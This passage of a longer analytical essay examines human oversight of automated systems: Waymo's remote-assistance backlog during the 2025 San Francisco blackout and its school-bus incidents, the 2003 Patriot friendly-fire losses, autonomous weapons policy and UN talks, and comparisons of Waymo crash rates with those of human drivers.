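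If each vehicle instead needs help every ten minutes, requests at first arrive at 300 a minute, still against a capacity of 140, and a queue forms. The queue eventually stops growing because waiting cars don't send new requests. This happens when 1,400 cars are still driving, since together they send 140 requests a minute. The other 1,600 are waiting or being served, and each gets its answer about 11 minutes after asking.

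The number of cars waiting or being served grows quickly. After *t* minutes it is roughly 1,600 × (1 − e^(−*t*/10)), which gives about 630 cars after five minutes, 1,000 after ten and 1,500 after half an hour. The agents reach their limit when each vehicle makes a request every 21 minutes, which is less than three times the quiet rate. A company could run for months with almost no waiting, and its averages would not show how close it was to that limit.

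Average demand is a good guide when cars get into difficulty independently. If 3,000 such cars each request help once an hour on average, the number of requests per minute is typically within about seven of 50, and a minute with 140 would practically never occur. But cars in the same city share a power grid, a phone network, the weather and often the same software. When one of these causes trouble, they all need help at once, and a bigger fleet makes the queue longer.

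### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) gives a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services in the state. Traffic lights began to fail around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 p.m. the company started calling some cars back because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests to confirm that it was safe to cross a junction where the lights were out rose well above normal. Answers slowed, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for them. At about 5.55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and began to park the cars or return them to its depots.

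Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or emergency workers moved it manually. SFCTA, the county transport authority, puts the number of manual retrievals at 63 or more. Its figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis is almost certainly a count of stops, since only 829 cars drove in the area. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

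The queue model's assumptions show how this could happen. If each request took 30 seconds, 829 cars making one request every six minutes would fully occupy 70 agents, even if the rest of the national fleet made no requests. A taxi crossing a city without traffic lights reaches several junctions in six minutes.

Because of the delays, Waymo cars also held up an ambulance and got in the way of firefighters heading to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The surge slowed responses on the hotline that emergency workers use to reach Waymo, and in one case the company took almost an hour to respond to the city. A hotline is a weak backup if the same event overloads it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the outage knocked out mobile networks, although Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog rather than lost connections.

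Within days, Waymo said it was revising its confirmation requests to suit the current size of its fleet. It had introduced them as a precaution when the fleet was small. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, so the cars send fewer requests about dark signals. A sudden rise in such requests now triggers an internal alert. Waymo also told the city that it had given hotline staff more training and set up a way of ranking problems by urgency.

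The alert is probably the most useful of these for the next unexpected event, because the request rate rises before long waits develop. In the queue model, the backlog has almost reached its full size after half an hour, but Waymo took almost an hour to suspend the service after requests surged. Marking a region helps with blackouts but would not reduce the questions caused by an earthquake or a flood.

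Koopman blamed the company's operations more than the cars. In Fortune, he called the episode an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once, and argued that it should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having problems. In Waymo's defence, the first few hours of the blackout arguably gave little reason to stop. His argument is much stronger for the period after 5 p.m., since a company that can't quickly find more agents can shorten the queue only by running fewer cars or having them send fewer questions. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes him calling on regulators to demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

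Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, raises a problem that extra staff would not solve. Some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. If agents answer requests in the order they arrive, they may spend time on a car that cannot move until someone frees the one in front of it. Smith has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests across the industry, and speculates that they can cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone. Better sorting and assignment would be easy to test in a simulation. Crandall and colleagues tried to compute which robot an operator should help next. They found that small changes in conditions could make the computed priorities wrong, and concluded that such a system should advise operators without overruling them.

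Waymo argued in its filing that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's new rules, partly because its cars recognised dead signals correctly in the vast majority of cases. This doesn't answer the criticism, because even if each car handles 95% of dark junctions alone and looks reliable on any single trip, hundreds of them can still send more requests for help than the staff can answer.

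### Wrong answers and the school buses

An agent who answers promptly can still be wrong. Waymo's long-running trouble with school buses began with a software fault, but it also includes an example of this. Drivers in every US state must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road.

In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October, which it recorded as *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

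In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the fault to a feature meant to keep its cars out of the way of buses. A software release dated 20 August had changed how the cars predicted the movements of other road users. A car would slow down or stop for a school bus as it should, but then sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive past the stop arm to get out of the way. Waymo installed a correction on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

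The August software probably doesn't explain every case. Atlanta's schools reported six incidents from May onwards, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The software did not reach most of the fleet until mid-September. In Austin, the school district counted 19 incidents by late November. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the 19 came after Waymo assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report.

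The district asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when buses collect and drop off children. This would have been a simple change to the operational design domain and needed no new software. Waymo declined. Wilkins reports in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses Isn't Working* that, according to the district's police chief, the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. At least one more violation followed the November correction.

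The Austin case of 12 January 2026 was a different kind of failure. The car stopped for a bus but drove on after a remote agent mistakenly answered "No" to its question. According to the NTSB, three other vehicles had already passed the bus when the car sent the question, and a fourth passed before the agent replied. This may have made the mistake easier, because someone watching traffic pass a bus could easily conclude that its signals were off. Poor visibility does not explain the mistake, since it was daylight and the weather was clear.

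Fixing the software that made cars drive on by themselves would not have prevented this, because the human check could separately lead to the same result. In this case, the car would have done better without the check if it had stayed where it was.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had stopped their school bus safety violations. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the date Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which quotes the agency's filing, notes that the query is not a finding and that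 the total number of incidents is hidden.

Without that total, the filing shows that the correction did not end the problem, but not whether it made much difference. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the correction had lasted almost a year, including about nine months of school. Even if the correction had halved the monthly rate, most of the incidents from the two periods combined would still fall in the later one. A lack of citations is also weaker evidence than a lack of incidents, because someone has to see or record a violation before the police can issue a citation. NHTSA intends to find out what caused the later incidents, which should show how many involved a wrong answer from a person.

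### What the companies told the Senate

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions to each of seven companies, and none would disclose how often remote staff help its cars. His office treats this as evidence that the companies may be exaggerating how independent the cars are.

The refusal matters even to someone who doesn't object to remote assistance. We know how many vehicles and agents Waymo has, but the queue calculation also requires the request rate and the time per request. The request rate is just as important for estimating errors. If 3,000 cars each ask one question an hour and agents answer one in a thousand wrongly, the fleet receives three wrong answers an hour, compared with three a day if each car asks once a day. Most of those answers would do no harm, but outsiders can't tell which rate is closer to the real one.

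The companies have one reasonable argument for caution about such figures, which is that a raw count of requests would exaggerate how much the cars depend on people. Waymo has told the California commission that it cannot always determine whether a stopped car needed the help it received, at least without an expert reviewing each case. Publishing a reviewed sample alongside the count would address this. In January 2026 Waymo claimed confidentiality for the number of stops during the blackout, and Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the commission only of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles. Three weeks later Waymo voluntarily released the number of stops. At the city's hearing in March, it still declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars in its operating fleet, how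 long disabled cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have more capacity.

The inquiry found that Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with remote staff overseas, and that it requires those staff to hold a local driving licence but not an American one. At Motional, a few remote workers have no US licence because of a physical disability. No federal standard covers the qualifications, response times or location of these staff.

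The wrong answer in Austin was probably not caused by a missing licence or a slow connection, both of which Markey's office asks about. The agent was in Michigan, and the Waymo staff without US licences work overseas. The car was stopped in front of a bus whose signals stayed on, so images delayed by a fraction of a second would have shown the same scene. Stricter licensing and faster networks may be good ideas for other reasons, but they probably would not have prevented this incident.

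All seven companies also assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo said its driving system "can also reject RA [remote assistance] suggestions if it deems it appropriate", but the Austin car did not reject the agent's "No".

This doesn't make the claim false. If an agent tells a car to proceed and a child is standing in front of it, the car's own sensors can keep it from moving, and according to Waymo's recall report, these functions kept working while its cars passed school buses. But a car asks a question when its software can't determine the answer with confidence, so it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer, and the protection is weakest for the facts it asks about. In Austin, the car could still have braked for a child it detected, but a child stepping out from behind the bus might have left it very little time.

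Remote driving adds further risk. Tesla told the senator that its remote staff can drive its cars at up to 10 mph. At that speed a car travels about 1.3 metres during a delay of 300 milliseconds, so the limit removes much of the danger but not all of it, especially next to a pedestrian. Even an exact count of crashes under remote control would not show whether it is safer or more dangerous than letting the car drive itself, unless the distance driven remotely were also known.

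### Questions that make a wrong answer less dangerous

The Austin question, "is this a school bus with active signals?", combines two questions. "No" can mean that the vehicle is not a school bus, or that it is one and its signals are off. A car that asked about each separately could compare the answers with its own observations. If the car had already recognised a large yellow bus with a stop arm, and the agent replied that the vehicle was not a school bus, the car would have reason to ask someone else. Answers about things the agent can see, such as whether a red light is flashing, are also easier to check afterwards than a general permission to go. The agent should be able to answer "I can't tell", so that they don't have to guess from a blurred picture.

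The two possible mistakes have very different consequences. A wrong "Yes" keeps the car waiting unnecessarily, and a wrong "No" sends it past children who may be crossing. The car should therefore need stronger evidence to drive on than to remain stopped. One way to do this is to treat the answer as evidence instead of as a command. Let *q* be the car's own estimate of the probability that the signals are active, and *e* the agent's error rate, assumed to be the same for both answers. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

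*q* × *e* / (*q* × *e* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *e*))

If the car starts with a risk estimate of 70% and agents are wrong 5% of the time (both invented numbers), one agent's "No" lowers the estimate to about 11%. A car that moves only when the risk is below 1% would stay where it is. If a second agent independently answers "No", the risk falls to about 0.6% and the car can go. This calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent, but two people who look at the same misleading image, with the same traffic driving past the bus, are likely to make the same mistake. Giving the second agent a different camera view and withholding the first agent's answer would help.

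Designers can also limit what an answer permits. Permission could apply only to the scene in the picture and expire after a few seconds, so that a delayed "go ahead" doesn't send the car into a scene that has changed. The car could start at walking pace and stop again if it detects flashing lights. These limits don't depend on the agent being right, and they give the car more chances to detect the agent's mistakes.

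Remaining stopped isn't always the safer default, as San Francisco's firefighters found. An unnecessary wait beside a school bus causes a short delay, but one at a dark junction with an ambulance approaching can do much more harm. The default for each question therefore has to depend on where the car is, and a car that has waited too long may need to move to a better place to stop. Waymo can now answer for a whole region at once during a blackout, which keeps the queue short but means that a mistake affects every car in the region. This is acceptable for dark signals if each car still treats every junction as a four-way stop and checks for traffic itself, but it would be reckless for school buses because their signals change from one minute to the next.

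These safeguards use the same staff who have to keep the queue short. If every request needed two agents for 30 seconds each, the fleet of 3,000 cars would occupy 50 instead of 25 of its 70 agents on a quiet day. The queue would begin to grow, even without an emergency, once each car sent requests more often than about every 43 minutes. A company would have to reserve the second opinion for answers that could send a car towards someone, and let one agent handle the rest.

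## Weapons and robots out of contact

A robotaxi that waits for a second opinion about a school bus usually loses only half a minute, but an air defence crew that waits that long may let a missile through. A drone whose radio link has failed cannot receive human guidance. In the last two cases, people have little or no chance to supervise the action, so they have to make most of the judgements beforehand.

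### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode, it does not fire until the crew authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless someone stops it, so the crew is on the loop. Operators can also abort an interceptor in flight.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units carried out eleven engagements. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

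The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the plane's flight path, as it began to descend, matched the profile of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Patriot's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They sent the radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code, but the Tornado did not answer because its transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery also had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted check. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.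 If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the second loss. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so units left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, which kept them from firing. Then radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the system was still in automatic mode and fired from the first available launcher. Since there was no ballistic missile, the interceptor's seeker searched for a target and found a US Navy F-18.

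The extra safeguard had turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor after launch. Hawley considers that criticism hindsight, and has never believed the launch crew knew for certain what it had fired at.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are easier to make. Hawley's early studies suggested that the mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the first guidance told crews not to use it. This changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot began to engage ballistic missiles, which move too fast for people to handle every step. Hawley warned in a 1992 paper that the Army was heading for trouble. After the 2003 losses, a specialist from the investigating team told him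 the paper had predicted everything.

### Why a veto gave little protection

A minute is longer than any takeover time in the driving studies, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had enough time to hold fire. They had no good reason to, because nearly everything they knew about the target came from the system they were supposed to check. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The British inquiry thought that a better view of the surrounding airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the plane as friendly.

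The low rate of mistakes per sortie also made an alarm look more trustworthy than it was. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the US defence secretary, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine ballistic missile engagements in 30 days. US units made two mistaken engagements, which is about one per 20,000 sorties but 18% of their eleven engagements. Friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate per sortie produced a substantial share of the alarms. A crew that knew only the error rate per sortie could easily conclude, wrongly, that an alarm was almost certainly real.

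A veto is useful only if the crew can tell a false alarm from a real one. Refusing all eleven engagements would have saved two aircraft and let nine missiles through. Treating alarms for ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles differently might have worked better, because all nine real targets were ballistic missiles and the only one of the eleven classified as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case is weak evidence, but the British inquiry also concluded that the criteria for anti-radiation missiles should have been much tighter, given what was known about Iraq's weapons.

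Training made a veto even less likely. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the training did not cover this. The British inquiry described the crew that fired on the Tornado as "fully trained", while the US Army's inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. Both findings can be right if the crew had completed a course that taught them to recognise threats but not false alarms.

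The crew also had to stay alert for an event that almost never happened. The general who commissioned Hawley's assessment described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley argues that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic. US policy required "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined it, and in his experience officials considered the requirement met if somebody was sitting at the console.

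Requiring a real decision from someone else also had a drawback. After Patriot shot down the F-18, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get approval first. Hawley says the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and it was lucky that no more missiles came.

The Defense Science Board nonetheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine missiles caused damage or loss of life among coalition forces. It recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted the Pentagon to fix the identification system, which had performed badly in many exercises before the war, and to set up safe return corridors for aircraft. By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had added oversight to the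 firing decision and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But it had not substantially lengthened training, and similar mistakes still happened in tests when events did not go as planned.

### When the link fails

The Patriot crew sat next to their equipment, but a drone pilot may be several kilometres away and depend on a radio link that an enemy can jam. Some attack drones can complete the last part of a flight without the link. The pilot selects a target on the video feed, and software keeps it in the camera's view and steers towards it after the link fails. The oversight window closes when the link fails, even if the drone is still several seconds from the target. If a child runs up to the target in those seconds, the pilot can't call off the attack and may not see the child.

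In this design a person has chosen the target, but other weapons search an area for anything that matches a stored description. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from a US advocacy group, lists Harpy-class loitering munitions, which circle while they search, among weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions. The distinction between the two designs is not firm, because tracking software that loses the chosen vehicle in smoke and picks up a similar one nearby has in effect chosen a new target.

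Companies sell guidance modules of the first kind, and drones with them have reached the war in Ukraine. It is much harder to establish how well they work, because success rates under jamming come largely from manufacturers, who have an interest in high figures. A hit rate also does not show how often a drone hit the wrong thing. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, describes concern about autonomous capabilities in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. But Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) cautions that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in individual attacks. Video of a strike usually doesn't establish this either, since it may look the same whether the pilot or the software was steering at the end.

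Losing contact is much less dangerous for a robot that can stop. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, so nobody can steer a rover around a rock in real time. Engineers send it a plan for the day. The rover checks the ground with its own cameras and stops if its wheels slip too much or it tilts too far. It can then wait until the engineers have studied the pictures, which usually means losing a day at worst.

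Radio barely penetrates seawater, so underwater vehicles communicate by sound, which travels about 1.5 kilometres per second and carries little data. A question from a vehicle 6 kilometres away takes four seconds to arrive, and the answer takes another four. If contact fails for too long, the vehicle can usually abandon its task and float to the surface. It can't surface under sea ice, so its designers have to plan another way out before the dive.

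A Mars rover can wait for an answer from Earth when it is parked, but not when it is landing, even though the distance is the same. When NASA's Perseverance landed in 2021, the descent through the atmosphere took about seven minutes, while a signal took more than eleven to reach Earth. The rover was already on the ground by the time engineers learned that the descent had begun.

The closest equivalent for a jammed attack drone is to break off, for example by flying to an empty area agreed in advance. The military loses the drone and the chance to strike, and soldiers who needed the strike may be in greater danger. These consequences can be serious, but they differ from those of an air defence system holding fire, which lets the incoming missile continue towards the people it threatens.

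### Should a person have to decide?

In the UN debate, an autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention after someone activates it. Anews explains that the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. This is the basis of the strongest argument for a ban. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. A commander can't weigh the harm of a particular attack without knowing where it will happen or who will be nearby. It is also harder to hold anyone accountable for an attack when no person chose the target.

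The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control.

The Tornado case counts against the view that a human decision is sufficient. According to the Ministry of Defence, the Patriot crew launched the missile and complied with the rules. Mandatory approval lets investigators identify who gave it, but it doesn't protect anyone if that person has no independent information and has learned to trust the machine. Supporters of a ban can reply that this is why they ask for meaningful control, and that their proposals would restrict missile interceptors without banning them. This is a good answer, although the two lost aircraft show that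 a weapon meant only for missiles can still kill people.

Others would have people make the judgement before the weapon is activated. A commander with hours to plan can decide which kinds of target a weapon may attack, in what area and for how long, and those limits still apply if the link fails. ARI argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, so it wants certification before the military awards a contract, when the design can still be changed.

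Limits can help even if the software doesn't improve, as the figures from Iraq show. If each sortie has the same small chance of causing a mistaken engagement, the expected number of mistakes is that chance multiplied by the number of sorties. At one in 20,500, the expected number for the 41,000 sorties is two. If safe corridors kept three quarters of those flights out of danger, it would fall to 0.5. Real flights don't all carry the same risk, but reducing the area or the hours in which a weapon may fire also reduces the opportunities for mistakes.

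Such limits fail if the weapon misidentifies what it sees or the plan is out of date. The Tornado's crew followed the published height and speed procedures, but these did not account for where the Patriot batteries were. A rule that allowed fire only at anti-radiation missiles would not have protected the plane either, because the software had classified the plane as one. An area that was empty when a commander approved it may have families driving through it an hour later. A shorter time limit reduces this danger but does not remove it, so the weapon still needs some way to detect that the situation has changed.

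The argument from speed is strongest when many missiles arrive at once. Suppose 20 missiles have to be engaged within a minute and a person needs 10 seconds for each decision. One person would need 200 seconds, and additional people would have to coordinate their decisions. Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts that defence against such an attack requires a high level of automation. He also warns that a crew can trust the system too little and hold it back when it needs to act.

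But the Defense Science Board found that a largely automatic protocol, suited to heavy missile attacks, was a poor match for conditions in Iraq, where there were nine ballistic missile engagements in a month and many friendly aircraft in the sky. Operators could use semi-automatic mode by default and switch to automatic only when a large attack begins. This would probably reduce mistakes on quiet days, but the switch would be another hurried decision. In the F-18 case, the tactical director either didn't know or forgot what mode his batteries were in.

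The need for speed in defence is also a weak argument for autonomy in attack. A defender has to respond when the missile arrives, but an attacker can often postpone or cancel a strike. Some strikes are urgent, such as one on a gun that is firing at troops, but the case for requiring a human decision generally seems much stronger for weapons that hunt people than for missile interceptors.

### What US policy requires

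The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report, describes the reviews that check whether weapons meet the design requirement.

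The 2023 text combines parts of all three positions. Senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before its first use in the field. Certain supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against very fast or very large attacks are exempt. Weapons must complete their engagements within a time frame and area that fit the commander's intentions, and if they can't, they must break off or ask an operator. The policy classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous if it only pursues targets an operator has selected. A drone that keeps following its pilot's chosen target after jamming cuts the link can therefore count as semi-autonomous, even though nobody can call it back.

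This text may already be out of date. In June 2026, the White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the text and ordered annual reviews. The deadline passed around the start of September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the definitions instead of replacing them, and notes that there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons".

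US targeting doctrine has meanwhile moved towards less direct human control. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revision that the military approved in April 2026 without announcing it. According to the doctrine, humans initiate actions in current systems, but AI is expected to initiate them in future systems while people monitor. The doctrine also states that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", while acknowledging serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts can be accurate, since the official was describing the present and the doctrine describes a possible future. But the doctrine applies the argument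 from speed to targeting in general, where it is weaker than in missile defence.

### The UN talks in November 2026

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Humanitarian law already applies to these weapons, but the convention has no protocol specifically for them. Its Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

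Governments instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible, but the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument.

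About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, but the convention works by consensus and the proposal failed. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Russia obstructed stricter limits. It also names Ukraine, which faces constant jamming, among the states that supported or would have accepted a protocol.

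The consensus rule will still apply when the experts report back, so one government will again be able to block a treaty. Some observers and former military officials therefore want states to prepare for a process outside the UN framework, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Such a process could produce binding rules sooner, but they would bind only the states that joined, and the countries that opposed a binding treaty in Geneva would probably stay out.

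## What the records of deployed robots show

Most public evidence on autonomous weapons comes from armed forces and manufacturers. Driverless cars are better documented because NHTSA has required companies in the United States to report their crashes since 2021. But calculating a crash rate also requires a measure of exposure, such as miles driven or hours worked near a robot. No national rule requires companies to publish their mileage, though Waymo does so voluntarily. Most other kinds of robot lack both a complete count of incidents and a known exposure.

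### Waymo compared with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares the number of crashes its cars had, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval (calculated) |
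|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals account only for random variation in Waymo's crash counts and treat the human rates as exact. The last interval is the widest because it is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

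Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate in its comparison because drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. Waymo does not correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably understates its advantage on those measures. The comparison leaves out freeways and cannot adjust for the time of day.

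Waymo also weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and this has a large effect. The human injury rate is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86 in all five places. The gap between its 90% reduction in San Francisco and its 65% reduction in Los Angeles therefore reflects the human benchmarks more than how its cars drive. Waymo's overall rate would still be 66% below the Phoenix benchmark, the lowest of the five.

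Waymo's staff chose the method, but a peer-reviewed journal published an earlier version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, which covered 56.7 million miles. The most useful outside check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from IIHS, a research institute funded by US car insurers. It reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024.

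Companies report scrapes that most drivers would never mention to the police. To make the two sets of records comparable, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, then removed those that happened on private land, under manual driving or without a real crash. Only 22% of the remaining 736 seemed serious enough to report. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, a rate of 1.28 per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

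The estimate is based on 64 crashes, so allowing for chance alone, the reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. The judgements are subjective, but at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case. The researchers relied on mileage and crash descriptions that Waymo supplied. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

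Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. In Waymo's newer data, nearly half of the injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions. A remote supervisor could do little about a driver approaching too fast from behind.

### A comparison with professional drivers

Critics ask whether taxi drivers would be a fairer benchmark than the average driver, who may be tired, drunk or looking at a phone. The advocacy group Open Plans and Hunter College compared Waymo with New York's taxi, Uber and Lyft drivers (Open Plans, *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*). Waymo had about 67% fewer injury crashes per mile, but 1.5 times as many crashes per mile in which someone died or was seriously injured.

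The second figure rests on too few crashes to support a conclusion. An opinion article, City Journal's *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?*, points out that the figure compares three Waymo crashes in 220 million miles with 16 New York crashes in 1.75 billion. The study's 95% intervals overlap, at 0.003 to 0.040 per million miles for Waymo and 0.005 to 0.015 for New York. According to Changing Lanes, one of Waymo's three crashes began when a human driver hit a line of stopped cars at 98 mph and pushed one of them into a Waymo. With one crash fewer, the two fleets would have about the same rate, and a single event should not decide the result. Dropping that crash from Waymo's count alone would still be unfair, because reckless strangers also add to the New York total.

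The New York data may also be unreliable. Gothamist reports that the researchers now cite "data discrepancies" between city agencies and differences in how they define these crashes. Open Plans acknowledges that the limited mileage prevents a firm conclusion. Its benchmark is still reasonable for a city deciding whether to replace professional drivers. Waymo does better on injury crashes, which are numerous enough to support a conclusion.

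None of these comparisons covers harm without a crash, such as when a Waymo car passes a school bus or blocks an ambulance. Waymo also leaves out crashes that its cars may have contributed to without touching anything, because police records of human drivers omit such vehicles too.

### Tesla's robotaxis

NHTSA had 43 crash reports on Tesla's robotaxis by autumn 2026, with a median pre-crash speed of 1 mph, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. Tesla's own safety report covers 3.1 million driverless miles between 22 January and 18 October 2026 and lists no injuries or airbag deployments. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over that distance, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*.

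Dividing the 43 reports by the 3.1 million miles would give a meaningless rate, because some of the crashes happened before January or with a safety monitor in the car, and Tesla's total leaves those miles out. Fortune (2026) reported an early estimate by the news site Electrek that did use miles with monitors. Electrek estimated one crash every 57,000 miles, nearly four times the rate Tesla gives for human drivers. But the crashes included a car reversing into a pole or tree at 1 mph, which few human drivers would report.

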